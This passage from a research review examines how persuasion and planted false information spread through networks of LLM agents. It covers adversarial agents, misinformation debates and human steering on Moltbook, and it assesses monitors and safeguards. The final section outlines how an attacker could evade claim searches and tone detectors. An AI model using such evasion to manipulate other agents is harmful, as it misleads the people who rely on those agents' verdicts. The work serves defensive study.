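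Agents exposed to opposing opinions do not always become more divided. In a case study in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), researchers changed only the rule that decided whose posts each agent saw. Agents that mostly saw distant opinions ended up much less polarised than those that mostly saw opinions like their own. Unlike persuaders with a fixed position, these agents could change their opinions.

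### Experiments that set who sees what

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance which agents a source can reach. Abedini and colleagues put one adversarial agent in each network of six. In some networks, all agents could read each other, while in others, five agents communicated only with a sixth at the hub. The table gives the average attack success rate after ten rounds.

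| Position of the attacker | Agents that read it directly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub | All five, who hear from nobody else | 65% |
| In a fully connected network | All five, who also read one another | 33% |
| At the edge, connected only to the hub | One | 24% |

An attacker at the edge, which reaches four of the five agents only through an intermediary, did much worse than one at the hub. But an attacker in the fully connected network had the same direct access to everyone as the hub attacker and succeeded only half as often. The hub's advantage therefore seems to come largely from being the only agent the others hear from.

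Passaro and colleagues also found that agents' influence depended on their position in the network. In their most uneven network, they measured how many agents had to insist on a different word before the rest abandoned an established one. This typically took 3 per cent of the population if these agents had the most connections, 16 per cent if the researchers placed them at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest. The persuader in the one-sided Twitter runs had the most followers, so those results come from a case that favoured the persuader.

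Adding another route for relays may change little if one already exists. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) fed misleading reports into 30 pairs of networks of twelve agents. In one network of each pair, agents could also publish reports for others to read. Among agents beyond the first recipient, 40 per cent verified a claim without support or requested an action they had no permission to take, both with and without publication, and no pair showed any difference. Agents in both versions passed work to one another privately, so the experiment can't show what would happen if no agent relayed anything.

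In Usman and Williamson's (2026) *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, each of 12 ordinary agents saw exactly one adversarial post per round after the first, whether the posts came from a single account or from four in rotation. On a stance scale from -3 to 3, four accounts shifted smaller models 0.057 points more than one account did and larger models 0.040 points less, but both differences could be due to chance. The agents saw all the posts directly, so the experiment tests whether several apparent sources persuade better than one, but not the effect of relaying.

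*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the last step in a relay, though it measures actions instead of stances. A team of agents produced a recommendation for a final agent, which chose whether to check a requirement first, act at once or do nothing. Zhu saved the recommendation and ran the final agent's step with the real message, with a neutral message in the same format and with no message. In teams of four, the final agent broke the rules in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with the neutral one and 1.0 per cent with none.

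The 16.4-point gap between the real and neutral messages comes from the recommendation's content. Withholding messages is not always safer. In tasks that Zhu designed so that the final agent needed information from other agents, the real message raised the rate of safe completion by 74.2 points compared with no message. Zhu chose these tasks to produce opposite results, so the percentages are not estimates of how often deployed systems fail.

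Zhu's recommendations came from the team itself, without influence from an outside persuader. Researchers could use the same method to test relayed persuasion in a network by saving a persuader's post and a neighbour's relay of it, then comparing the same five groups of receivers as in the high-street example.

Evidence from a real network is harder to interpret. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, commenting on a post had no measurable effect on the content of an agent's later posts. But the analysis covers only what agents wrote, so it could have missed changes of stance. In the Twitter-network simulations, agents rarely mentioned the changes of stance that the researchers detected.

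## How false content spreads through agents that do not intend to deceive

In the Twitter-network simulations, the researchers told one or two agents to persuade the others. But a manipulator may not need to control any agent. If an agent finds a manipulator's misleading web page and repeats its claim to other agents in good faith, the claim reaches agents that never saw the page.

The colleagues may not catch the mistake. Zeng's agents, for example, copied a planted wrong name about as reliably as the right one. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) cites a digital forensics case in which an examiner interpreted file timestamps using an unsupported assumption about Windows 10. The language models that reviewed the interpretation had the knowledge to dispute it, but most of them confirmed it.

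### Misleading passages in groups of three

Becker and colleagues tested how much one agent's false information affects a group. They used 1,142 questions of three kinds. WinoGrande questions ask which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. ETHICS questions ask whether most people would consider an action ethical. Complex Web Questions (CWQ) ask for facts that take several steps to work out. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false statement meant to suggest a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, propaganda and satire. The collection, called MINT, contains 10,278 passages.

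Many of the passages don't clearly point to a wrong answer. One question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). The false statement is only that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which often confuses travellers. The researchers therefore had two other models check the passages, and in the group experiments used only those that both classified as misleading. This left 98 questions from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande.

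Each group consisted of three copies of one publicly downloadable model: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. Zero to three of the agents received the false passage as extra information. Their instructions contained no hint that it might be wrong, except in a separate test of a one-sentence warning. Here, "misinformed" means that an agent received the passage, whether or not it believed it, and "uninformed" means that an agent did not receive it.

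The agents spoke in a fixed order for three turns and then voted, with up to two more turns if they tied. The researchers also scored each debate by the last speaker's final answer, a measure they call consensus.

For comparison, the same model answered each question three times separately, and the majority answer counted as the group's. The false passage appeared in as many of these runs as there were debating agents who saw it, so direct exposure was the same, but no run could relay the passage to another. Without this comparison, a debate with one misinformed agent could look robust just because the other two agents outnumbered it.

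### Debate compared with a silent vote

A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of question. Relevant true passages raised accuracy, while irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed it by at most 6 points, with one exception. The false claims therefore caused the harm, not the extra text. The style of the passage made little difference.

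The group experiments used the most effective passages. On ETHICS, these lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 points for the passages that failed the check. The group results below are for GPT-OSS on ETHICS.

| Misinformed agents | Accuracy of the silent vote | Accuracy of debate followed by a vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 89% |
| One of three | 85% | 73% |
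| Two of three | 39% | 53% |
| All three | 30% | 43% |

When one of three agents is misinformed, a vote without debate is hardly affected, because the other two usually outvote it. If the agents debate before voting, the misinformed agent can change the others' minds. When two are misinformed, a vote without debate becomes much less accurate, and debate helps, perhaps because the third agent can change minds too.

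The next table shows the accuracy of debate minus that of the silent vote, in percentage points, for every model and kind of question.

| Model and questions | One misinformed | Two misinformed | Three misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CWQ | -4 | -1 | +6 |
| Llama, ETHICS | -7 | +21 | +11 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | -8 | -7 | -7 |
| GLM, CWQ | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GLM, ETHICS | -7 | +21 | +24 |
| GLM, WinoGrande | -2 | +14 | +5 |
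| GPT-OSS, CWQ | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| GPT-OSS, ETHICS | -12 | +14 | +13 |
| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | -6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. It did worse on ETHICS for all three models, although only GPT-OSS's loss remained significant after correction for the study's 72 comparisons. When the last speaker decided, the losses on ETHICS grew to between 15 and 20 points, and all three were significant after correction.

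When most of the group was misinformed, debate recovered up to 24 points if the agents voted and up to 29 if the last speaker decided. Llama on WinoGrande was the clear exception. Even after debate, groups in which all three agents had the false passage scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent without it.

The 24-point gain occurred when all three agents were misinformed, so it can't have come from correction by an agent that wasn't. The agents may have noticed problems with the passage as they discussed it. But the prompts also differed. In debates the passage was in the agent's role description, whereas in the silent vote it came at the end of the question, where it may have had more influence. If so, part of debate's apparent advantage comes from the position of the passage. This wouldn't explain why debate failed to help when only one agent was misinformed, since the same difference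 should have favoured debate there too.

Debate also used more tokens per question (10,000 to 50,000) than the silent vote (900 to 4,800). Without false passages, debate changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

### How the wrong answer reaches the other agents

The WinoGrande debates come close to measuring relayed influence. When one of the three agents had the passage, the other two gave the wrong answer 16 to 20 per cent of the time in the first turn and 23 to 26 per cent in the third. In debates where no agent had a passage, the error rate was 13 to 16 per cent. The passage therefore seems to have raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points among agents that never read it.

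Reading the passage directly had a larger effect than hearing from a misinformed agent in a debate. When agents answered separately for the silent vote, reading the passage raised the error rate on the same questions by 26 to 46 percentage points. The comparison is rough because each uninformed agent in a debate also heard from another uninformed agent, which could offset the misinformed one's influence.

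To find out why the wrong answer spread, Becker and colleagues calculated an *adoption rate*, which is how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with a particular colleague in one turn gave that colleague's answer in the next. These are the rates from the first turn to the second, with the range across the three models.

| Questions | When the colleague was misinformed | When the colleague was uninformed |
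|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 10–32% | 26–39% |
| ETHICS | 20–25% | 48–50% |
| WinoGrande | 18–28% | 44–71% |

Agents were less likely to adopt a misinformed colleague's answer than an uninformed one's. But misinformed agents disagreed with their colleagues much more often, in 50 to 93 per cent of pairs compared with 7 to 39 per cent for uninformed agents. For example, if a misinformed agent disagreed with a colleague in 60 debates out of 100 and persuaded the colleague in a quarter of those 60, it would change 15 answers. An uninformed agent that disagreed in 10 debates and persuaded the colleague in half of them would change only 5.

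The adoption rates do not show that a false passage makes an agent less persuasive. An uninformed agent that disagrees usually has the right answer, which should be easier for others to accept. A fairer comparison would use an uninformed agent that had reached the same wrong answer by itself. From the second turn to the third, the difference in adoption rates between agents given a false passage and uninformed agents was small enough to be due to chance.

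ETHICS and WinoGrande questions have only two possible answers, so an agent that changes its mind for any reason adopts the answer it disagreed with. The rates therefore include some changes that the colleague did not cause.

### The advantage of speaking last

Agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of disagreements when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. The rate probably exaggerates this difference because it counts only agents that disagree with the misinformed agent at the end of a turn. When the misinformed agent speaks first, the others see its answer before giving their own, so the rate excludes any it persuades immediately and counts only those that have already rejected its answer. When it speaks last, the others have not yet read its answer when they first disagree with it.

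Comparing voting with consensus gives better evidence that speaking order matters. With one misinformed agent, voting was more accurate than consensus on ETHICS for all three models. Most of the difference came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last and, under consensus, decided for the group.

A fixed speaking order can also make false information look unusually persuasive. In another set of debates, where the misinformed agent always spoke last, its adoption rate with Llama on CWQ was 60 points higher than an uninformed agent's. That advantage disappeared when the misinformed agent was equally likely to speak first, second or last. Someone planting a misleading page would therefore benefit from reaching the agent that speaks last or writes the team's conclusion.

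### True information spread further than false

Becker and colleagues also ran debates in which some agents received a true passage that supported the right answer. On WinoGrande, one correctly informed agent produced 48 to 81 per cent of the improvement that three did, while one misinformed agent caused only 25 to 28 per cent of the loss that three did. The gap was smaller on CWQ, and GLM showed no gap there.

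These are shares of different amounts. Groups with no passages already answered 83 to 87 per cent of the checked WinoGrande questions correctly, so true information could raise accuracy by at most 17 points, whereas three false passages lowered it by 31 to 42. A quarter of that loss is about 8 to 10 points, or about half of the largest possible gain. One misinformed agent may therefore lower accuracy by roughly as much as one well-informed agent raises it.

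Uninformed agents could check what they heard against their own knowledge, which may be why the true passages spread further. They would have less relevant knowledge for judging a rumour about a council's plans. The agents in Hsu and colleagues' study also had their own evidence when they moved partway back from a stance they had inherited.

The uninformed agents, which had not read the passage, rarely corrected a misinformed colleague. In groups of five answering WinoGrande questions, only 10 to 36 per cent of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. For Llama, the share rose from 15 per cent with two uninformed colleagues to 36 per cent with four, but the other models showed no clear benefit from a larger majority. Groups with an uninformed majority usually got the right answer because the majority outvoted the misinformed agents, most of which kept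 their wrong answers. Those agents could repeat the errors if they later work with others.

All the agents in a group were copies of one model, and the passages were written for benchmark questions with right answers. The study did not test how easily false claims spread on disputed political questions or among different models.

### Human steering on Moltbook

AI agents already read one another's public posts. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its homepage later claimed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of these agents also work as personal assistants or write software, so a false claim they read on the site could affect that work.

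None of the Moltbook studies described here can separate relayed influence from direct exposure, or reliably separate either from human steering. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no humans in the loop, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the site's checks to run spam campaigns. Even agents that post by themselves follow files in which a person has set out their beliefs, personality and posting rules. If two agents start promoting the same view, one may have persuaded the other, or their owners may have given them similar instructions.

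*Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily check, because the instructions are hidden from them. Nearly a third of the posts in that study had the same title and text as another post. Agents relaying messages they had read could produce this pattern, but so could one person running many accounts. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed at the time. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether every account it studied was an AI agent.

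Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. Agents on Moltbook typically wake every few hours, read new posts and decide whether to write something. Li reasoned that an agent should post at regular intervals if left alone, but irregularly if it is responding to a person's prompts. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25.

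Li classed agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six themes Li traced, which included hostility to humans and a religion based on crustacean symbolism, began with an agent classed as autonomous.

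The test can miss autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, with no human involvement. Its score is √(1 - *p*), or 0.71 if it posts half the time. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. A score above 1 needs another explanation, but that could be a technical fault or an agent that posts more when it finds something interesting.

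Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. Li reports in one part of the paper that human-influenced agents returned first, because somebody had to reconnect them, and in another that autonomous agents resumed before people returned to their accounts, because they needed no manual work. These explanations contradict each other, yet Li presents both as support for the method. The timing classes were also unrelated to Li's two other signs of human involvement, promotional or task-like wording and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account. Li takes this to mean that each captures a different kind of influence, but it could also mean that timing is a poor measure of steering.

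### What reply threads can show about influence

Li also measured how quickly the features of an opening post faded in the replies below it. The half-life was 0.58 levels of reply in threads started by human-influenced agents and 0.72 in those started by autonomous ones. At that rate, about 30 and 38 per cent of the features would remain after one level. This resembles the fading of content in a transmission chain, but an agent several levels down may have read the opening post as well as the replies. Li also did not measure the opinions of the agents who wrote the replies.

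*MoltNet* (2026) found more conflict in threads that began with hostile posts. The hostility may have spread from one agent to another, but a divisive subject could have provoked the early and later posts independently. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the reply links in its own data show association rather than causation, and calls for controlled simulations.

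High engagement with a post is not evidence that it influenced readers either. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents in the Wild* that adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones. Some of that engagement may have been objections, and an agent can upvote a post without changing its mind.

Long chains of replies are rare on Moltbook. In Li's data, 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares the site to a forum where many agents broadcast and few interact. This suggests agents encounter most claims in original posts. But an agent can also read a claim in one thread and repeat it in a new post, which would look original in the reply data.

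In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on Moltbook and wrote the files that set each one's personality, model and rules. This avoids part of the problem of steering, because the researchers knew what instructions the agents had. The same approach could test relayed influence if researchers also controlled what their agents read and used comparison groups like those in the high-street example. They would also have to keep upvotes and other signs of popularity the same, because the site shows these with the posts (*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, 2026).

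METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides clearer evidence that messages from other agents can change what agents do. It describes agents in an OpenAI evaluation taking on tasks from one another and achieving things they could not have alone. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent.

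## What monitoring misses and which safeguards have been tested

A person or language model monitoring a group of agents for manipulation could search their messages to one another for claims from a known propaganda source, or for agents saying they have changed their minds. In two of the studies described above, agents' stances changed while their messages contained few such signs.

### Changes of stance that agents did not explain

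In the Taiwanese recall chains, Hsu and colleagues found that only 4.9 per cent of the first agent's written reasons repeated any specific claim from the ten comments it had read. The average shift towards recall was still +0.147 for the other 95.1 per cent, not far below the +0.171 for all reasons.

These percentages correspond to 14 and 274 of the 288 reasons. If both averages cover the same 288, the 14 reasons that repeated a claim came with an average shift of about +0.64, or nearly two steps on the seven-point scale. Searching for repeated claims would therefore have found some large shifts, but those 14 reasons account for only about 18 per cent of the total shift, so blocking them would have left most of the influence in place.

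GPT-4.1 compared the comments with one reason at a time, without knowing the agent's stance, and had to support each match with a quotation from the reason. No human checked its judgements, but only a high miss rate would change the conclusion. If half the reasons had repeated a claim, GPT-4.1 would have had to miss about nine in ten of them.

The narrow definition of a repeated claim is a bigger concern. The instructions excluded arguments that an agent could have drawn entirely from the official evidence, unless they had the distinctive appeal of the comments. Suppose a comment accuses a legislator of blocking the budget, and the agent then cites a budget vote from its file. The comment may have drawn the agent's attention to the vote, but GPT-4.1 would probably not have counted a match. A monitor would have the same difficulty detecting the influence, because the agent's stated reason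 would be true and properly sourced.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked "through tone rather than argument". The reasons became more negative in 28 of the 32 recalls, with the overall score falling from -0.032 to -0.128 on a scale from -1 to 1. Their length and certainty did not change detectably. But a case for removing an official naturally contains more criticism than a case for keeping one, so the negative tone could be a result of the shift in opinion rather than its cause.

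Tone would also be a poor warning sign. Hsu and colleagues could detect a change of about 0.1 because they averaged over many reasons and compared them with matching runs without the comments. Someone reading a single reason from a system in use can do neither.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* covers the other sign, agents saying that they have changed their minds. Only 0.18 per cent of the ordinary agents' messages stated a reversal and 0.11 per cent a hardening of view, although 12.4 per cent softened an earlier position. An agent needs to announce a reversal only once, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the share of agents whose views shifted. But if each agent wrote ten messages, for example, fewer than 2 per cent of agents could have announced a reversal.

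This evidence is weaker than the Taiwanese result because many of the measured shifts were too small to count as reversals. Some of the movement with one persuader may also have come from how the program converted stances into words and back, in which case the agents would have had no change to announce.

The persuaders in the same simulations wrote a plan before each message, and a monitor might also read these plans. GPT-5-mini labelled the plans and messages for six persuasion tactics described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as appeals to authority. Of the tactics in the plans, 72.7 per cent also appeared in the messages. The largest gap was for social proof, or pointing out that other people agree, which appeared in 84.8 per cent of plans and 49.6 per cent of messages. Someone who read only the plans would therefore overestimate how often the receivers saw these tactics.

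Two people checked GPT-5-mini's labels for 50 messages and judged them correct in 87.3 per cent of 600 checks. They saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They checked the labels for tactics in messages, but not the labels for tactics in plans or for the agents' stated changes of view, so labelling mistakes could explain part of the gap.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

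Researchers have tested some safeguards against relayed influence and only proposed others. Few of the tests measured the drawbacks of a safeguard when nobody is attacking the system.

| Safeguard | Test so far | Cost measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a verdict with one based on verified evidence alone | None as an alarm | None |
| Keep untrusted text from later agents | Three-agent chains | None |
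| Forward verdicts without written reasons | Three-agent chains | None |
| Choose which model reads untrusted text | Comparison of three models | None |
| Warn agents that information may be wrong | Debates with false, true and no passages | Accuracy with true or no passages |
| Tell receivers to check arguments | One persuader arguing for wrong answers | None |
| Log who saw what from whom | None as a safeguard | None |
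| Record and check each change of belief | Prototype, but not for relayed persuasion | Blocking of harmless cases |

### Comparing a verdict with a clean one

If a model's stated reason for a verdict reveals little, an operator can ask the same model to judge the case again from verified evidence alone. A large difference between the two verdicts suggests that something other than that evidence affected the first. Hsu and colleagues used verdicts based only on verified evidence to measure drift, and they propose using them to detect manipulation too. They did not test how many manipulated verdicts this check would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

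False alarms could be common because the average shift at the first agent was only about half a step on the seven-point scale, and a model's answers to the same question can vary slightly by chance. Verdicts also drifted in chains where no agent had seen the comments, by amounts that depended on the models and their order.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 verdicts are manipulated, and an alarm catches 60 of them but also flags 20 per cent of the other 900. Then 180 of its 240 alarms will be false. The comparison is more useful for averages. Verdicts on 32 recalls that have all tended to move the same way are better evidence of a problem than a single verdict.

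The check requires at least one extra model call per verdict, and somebody has to decide which evidence counts as verified. It can also flag a verdict that changed for a good reason. If a comment contains true news that has not reached the official file, an agent that takes it into account should reach a different verdict from the clean one.

### Changing what later agents receive

A system can also stop untrusted text from passing from one agent to the next. In the recall chains, hiding the comments from the two later agents reduced their average shift by about a quarter, though the published p-value implies that the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 per cent to nearly half.

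Hsu and colleagues also present the relay itself as a safeguard. Two handoffs removed more than half of the first agent's shift, but each verdict required three agents' work. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extra time or text, or whether a chain is less accurate than a single agent on ordinary work.

Removing the written reason from the handoff had a larger effect, cutting drift by almost four fifths. This was the most effective measure tested on the recall chains, but it could greatly reduce accuracy. Condensed handoffs lowered accuracy in the mathematics experiments, and a verdict without a reason is even more condensed.

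Hsu and colleagues suggest marking which parts of a handoff the sources support, so that the next agent could use the supported facts and treat the rest with caution. Nobody tested this on the recall chains. It might not help much there, because an agent that picks only unflattering facts from the official record can support every one of them and still pass on a slanted judgement.

### Choosing the model that reads untrusted text

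The pro-recall comments moved Claude about four times as far as Gemini, which suggests putting Gemini in the exposed position, but GPT-4.1 moved least in response to the anti-recall comments. The differences between models in response to the anti-recall comments were small and may be due to chance, but they are a reason to test models on the intended task and in both directions before choosing one.

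Turning on a model's reasoning mode may also make it harder to persuade of wrong answers. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, a later version of their 2025 study of persuasion between models, Zhao, Li and colleagues report that using this mode in the receiver lowered the rate of such persuasion by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent the reasoning behind it. Telling models without such a mode to think step by step had a smaller effect. Reasoning before every answer takes more time and computing power.

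The model that shifts least may not be the best at evaluating comments. Gemini may have identified the comments as campaign material, or it may be slow to respond to any new information. Hsu and colleagues showed the models only slanted comments, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. A fairer comparison would include some comments that correct real mistakes in the official evidence.

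### Telling agents to be sceptical

As the simplest safeguard, Becker and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions for all three agents in a debate, warning them that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling them to check it against the task and their own knowledge.

When all three agents had the false passage, the warning significantly improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question type. The largest gain was 18 percentage points when the agents voted and 28 when the last speaker's answer decided the result. The false passages had lowered accuracy in these debates by 14 to 47 points, so the warning generally recovered only part of the loss.

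With one misinformed agent, the warning helped in four of the nine combinations, by 6 to 10 points. In most of the others, the two uninformed agents could already outvote the misinformed one. Every agent received the warning, so we can't tell whether it made the misinformed agent less likely to accept the passage or made the other two less likely to accept what that agent told them. Only the second effect would be a defence against relayed influence. Giving the warning to the uninformed agents alone would separate the two effects.

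Becker and colleagues also tested whether the warning reduced voting accuracy when agents had a true passage or none, a check that is rare in this research. Accuracy changed by between -6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. However, each comparison used only about 100 to 150 questions, so the study could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

The true passages are also a fairly easy test of whether scepticism does harm. On WinoGrande, the groups answered most questions correctly without help, so the true passages usually supported answers the agents would have given anyway. Scepticism is riskier when an agent is wrong and a colleague has the correction. Testing the warning only on questions that agents first got wrong would show how often it makes them reject good advice.

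Adding an agent to check the debate never raised accuracy. Just before the vote, this agent read the discussion and listed every claim that the task did not support. The list changed 2 to 25 per cent of the final answers, and on ETHICS it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 and 8 points. Becker and colleagues think the list came too late, after the agents had stated their solutions. The checker may also have cast doubt on good arguments, since it could list any background fact that an agent brought to a moral question. The researchers tested it only with one misinformed agent, when the majority was often already right.

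Zhao and colleagues instead prompted the receivers to check messages themselves, by examining the logic and evidence and identifying claims that were unsupported or purely rhetorical. When Llama-3-8B argued for wrong answers to academic questions, receivers with this prompt adopted those answers less often and kept their original ones more often than those without it.

But Llama argued only for wrong answers, and only on questions that the receivers had already answered correctly. A receiver that ignored every message would therefore have got a perfect score, even though it would also have ignored any message that corrected its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can suppress useful changes of mind, but this test could not measure how often it does.

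Too much suspicion could do considerable harm in a team whose members depend on one another. In Zhu's tests of the final step in a relay, a message from the team greatly increased safe completion on tasks designed so that the last agent needed the message. An agent too suspicious to use such a message would lose much of that benefit.

Argument checking might also miss the influence found in the recall chains. If a reason cites only facts from the official record, a receiver can check each one and find nothing wrong. The receiver would need the record itself to notice which facts the reason leaves out.

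### Logs of who saw what

A monitor that cannot recognise influence in the text may still be able to trace its possible sources. The simulation in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* logged every item in an agent's feed, including its author, how it reached the agent and which persuader it originated from. The researchers used these exposure logs to separate original posts from relays, and recommend keeping such logs in real systems. They did not test whether an operator could use the logs to detect or stop manipulation.

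Logs would be most useful once somebody has identified a bad source. If a web page turns out to be false, the operator can look up which agents read it, which agents read their messages, and which verdicts to check again. Ben could also have learned from logs that the council rumour he heard four times came from one cleaner. But many of Enke and Zimmermann's participants double counted an estimate even though they knew exactly how the messages overlapped. A program that combines the repeats before an agent reads them might therefore work better than a list of sources.

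A list of agents exposed to a persuader doesn't show which ones were influenced. Agents in the two-persuader simulations saw about 50 posts from each persuader, so such a list would have included nearly every agent. Links are also hard to record when an agent writes a new post without quoting or replying to anything, because the log contains everything the agent had seen by then but not which item gave it the idea. Keeping such detailed records takes storage and may expose private messages, neither of which the simulation measured.

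### Auditable belief updates

A proposal from October 2026 would record changes of belief as well as messages. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest storing each of an agent's beliefs with five pieces of information:

- how strongly the agent holds it;
- how uncertain it is;
- the evidence for it;
- how reliable the source is;
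- how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation.

A language model would read each incoming message and propose changes to these records. A check that Li and colleagues call a "Cognitive Firewall" would limit or reject any large change that had little supporting evidence and targeted a vulnerable belief. In one of their examples, an assistant tells a worried investor that visionary leaders see volatility as the price of success. This appeals to the investor's self-image but adds no evidence about the risk, so the firewall should reject the proposed change.

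The proposal also covers agreement within a group. In simplified form,

new belief = belief after reading the message + γ × λ × pull of the group's opinion,

where λ is how strongly the group normally influences the agent, and γ runs from 0 to 1 depending on how trustworthy the agreement is. Suppose the agreement of four friends would normally move Ben 10 points. If γ is 0.2 because all four heard the story from Dan, they move him only 2 points. Li and colleagues would base γ on the independence of the sources, the evidence, signs of coordination and whether the agreement extends across separate groups. The main text of their paper does not specify how to combine these four measures, which would probably be the hardest part.

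Their simulations show less manipulation with the firewall than without it. But they chose the rules for how beliefs changed in both cases, so the simulations illustrate the idea but don't show that it works on real agents.

Li and colleagues also built a prototype firewall. On 1,013 cases designed to elicit deceptive answers about images and text, GPT-4o mini judged 67.9 per cent of a model's responses unsafe without the firewall and 8.2 per cent unsafe with it. The firewall wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. In another test, of attacks through an agent's tools and memory, agents without the firewall chose the attacker's tool in 26 of 400 cases (6.5 per cent). With the firewall, no attack got through and the agents could still use every safe tool. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and neither test measured how an opinion passes from one agent to another.

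The firewall also depends on knowing what evidence caused a change. A recall agent influenced by the comments might list only official evidence for its new stance, which would make its belief record look sound. Running the agent again without the comments could reveal their influence, but would take another call.

Li and colleagues discuss several other drawbacks. Translating conversations into belief records can introduce errors that build up over time, and an overcautious firewall may block harmless messages. If the system also keeps records of its users' beliefs, a manipulator could use them to find the people who are easiest to sway.

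### When later agents should see the original

In the recall chains, more of the manipulation persisted when later agents received the original comments, which is a reason to keep sources from them. The mathematics experiments seem to support the opposite, because giving a later stage the original problem again recovered much of the accuracy lost in a condensed handoff.

A mathematics problem defines the task, so a later stage that rereads the original can correct what an earlier stage misunderstood or left out. The recall comments, however, were deliberately one-sided evidence, so showing them again repeated the slant. Every agent in those chains already had the question and the full official evidence, so later agents did not need the comments to reach a verdict.

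A text may define one task but not another. If agents are summarising the resident's post about the high street, later agents need the post to catch mistakes in earlier summaries. But if they are advising the council on whether to close the street, the post is one side's case, and traffic counts and shop takings would help later agents more than rereading it.

A designer therefore has to know what role a text plays in the task, who could have written or altered it, and how the system selected it. The last is easy to overlook. The ten comments came from a collection of 82,325, but even a perfectly representative sample of comments would have been a poor guide to what voters thought, because the recall campaign dominated Threads and still lost the vote.

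What else the receiver can read also matters. An agent with a complete official file doesn't need the comments, but one that sees only the previous agent's message, and not the original, depends entirely on the intermediary because it has nothing to check the message against.

Some texts contain both information that agents need and false claims. A customer's email, for example, may be the only description of a problem but also make false claims about who caused it. A summary could leave out important details of the problem, while passing on the whole email exposes every agent to the false claims. Later agents could instead read the email with its claims marked as unverified, but none of these experiments tested that compromise.

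None of these experiments measured both effects in one system. The mathematics experiments measured accuracy and the recall experiment measured stance, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy a designer would lose for a given reduction in manipulation. An experiment could test this by giving agents a document that contains both necessary facts and a slanted argument, varying whether later agents see it, and measuring those agents' factual accuracy and how far the document shifts their stance.

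### Attackers who know the safeguards

None of these tests used an attacker who adapted to the way agents relay messages. Hsu and colleagues reused the same ten comments from an ordinary campaign. In Becker and colleagues' debates, a language model wrote the false passages in advance, with no information about the warning. The persuaders in the Twitter networks had instructions to adapt to other agents' reactions, but they faced no safeguard.

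An attacker who knew the system could try to evade its safeguards in several ways. He could avoid a search for repeated claims by pointing the first agent to damaging facts already in the official record. He could get past a tone detector by making the same case calmly. If the system forwarded only verdicts, he could try to move the first agent's number as far as possible, perhaps with the more extreme comments that worked best in the recall experiment. Zhao and colleagues warn that an adaptive persuader may be able to bypass their argument-checking prompt.

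A harder test would let the attacker see the last agent's verdict and rewrite the comments over many attempts. It would compare matching systems with and without the safeguard. Some of the other messages should contain true corrections, so that a safeguard can't succeed just by making agents ignore everything they receive.
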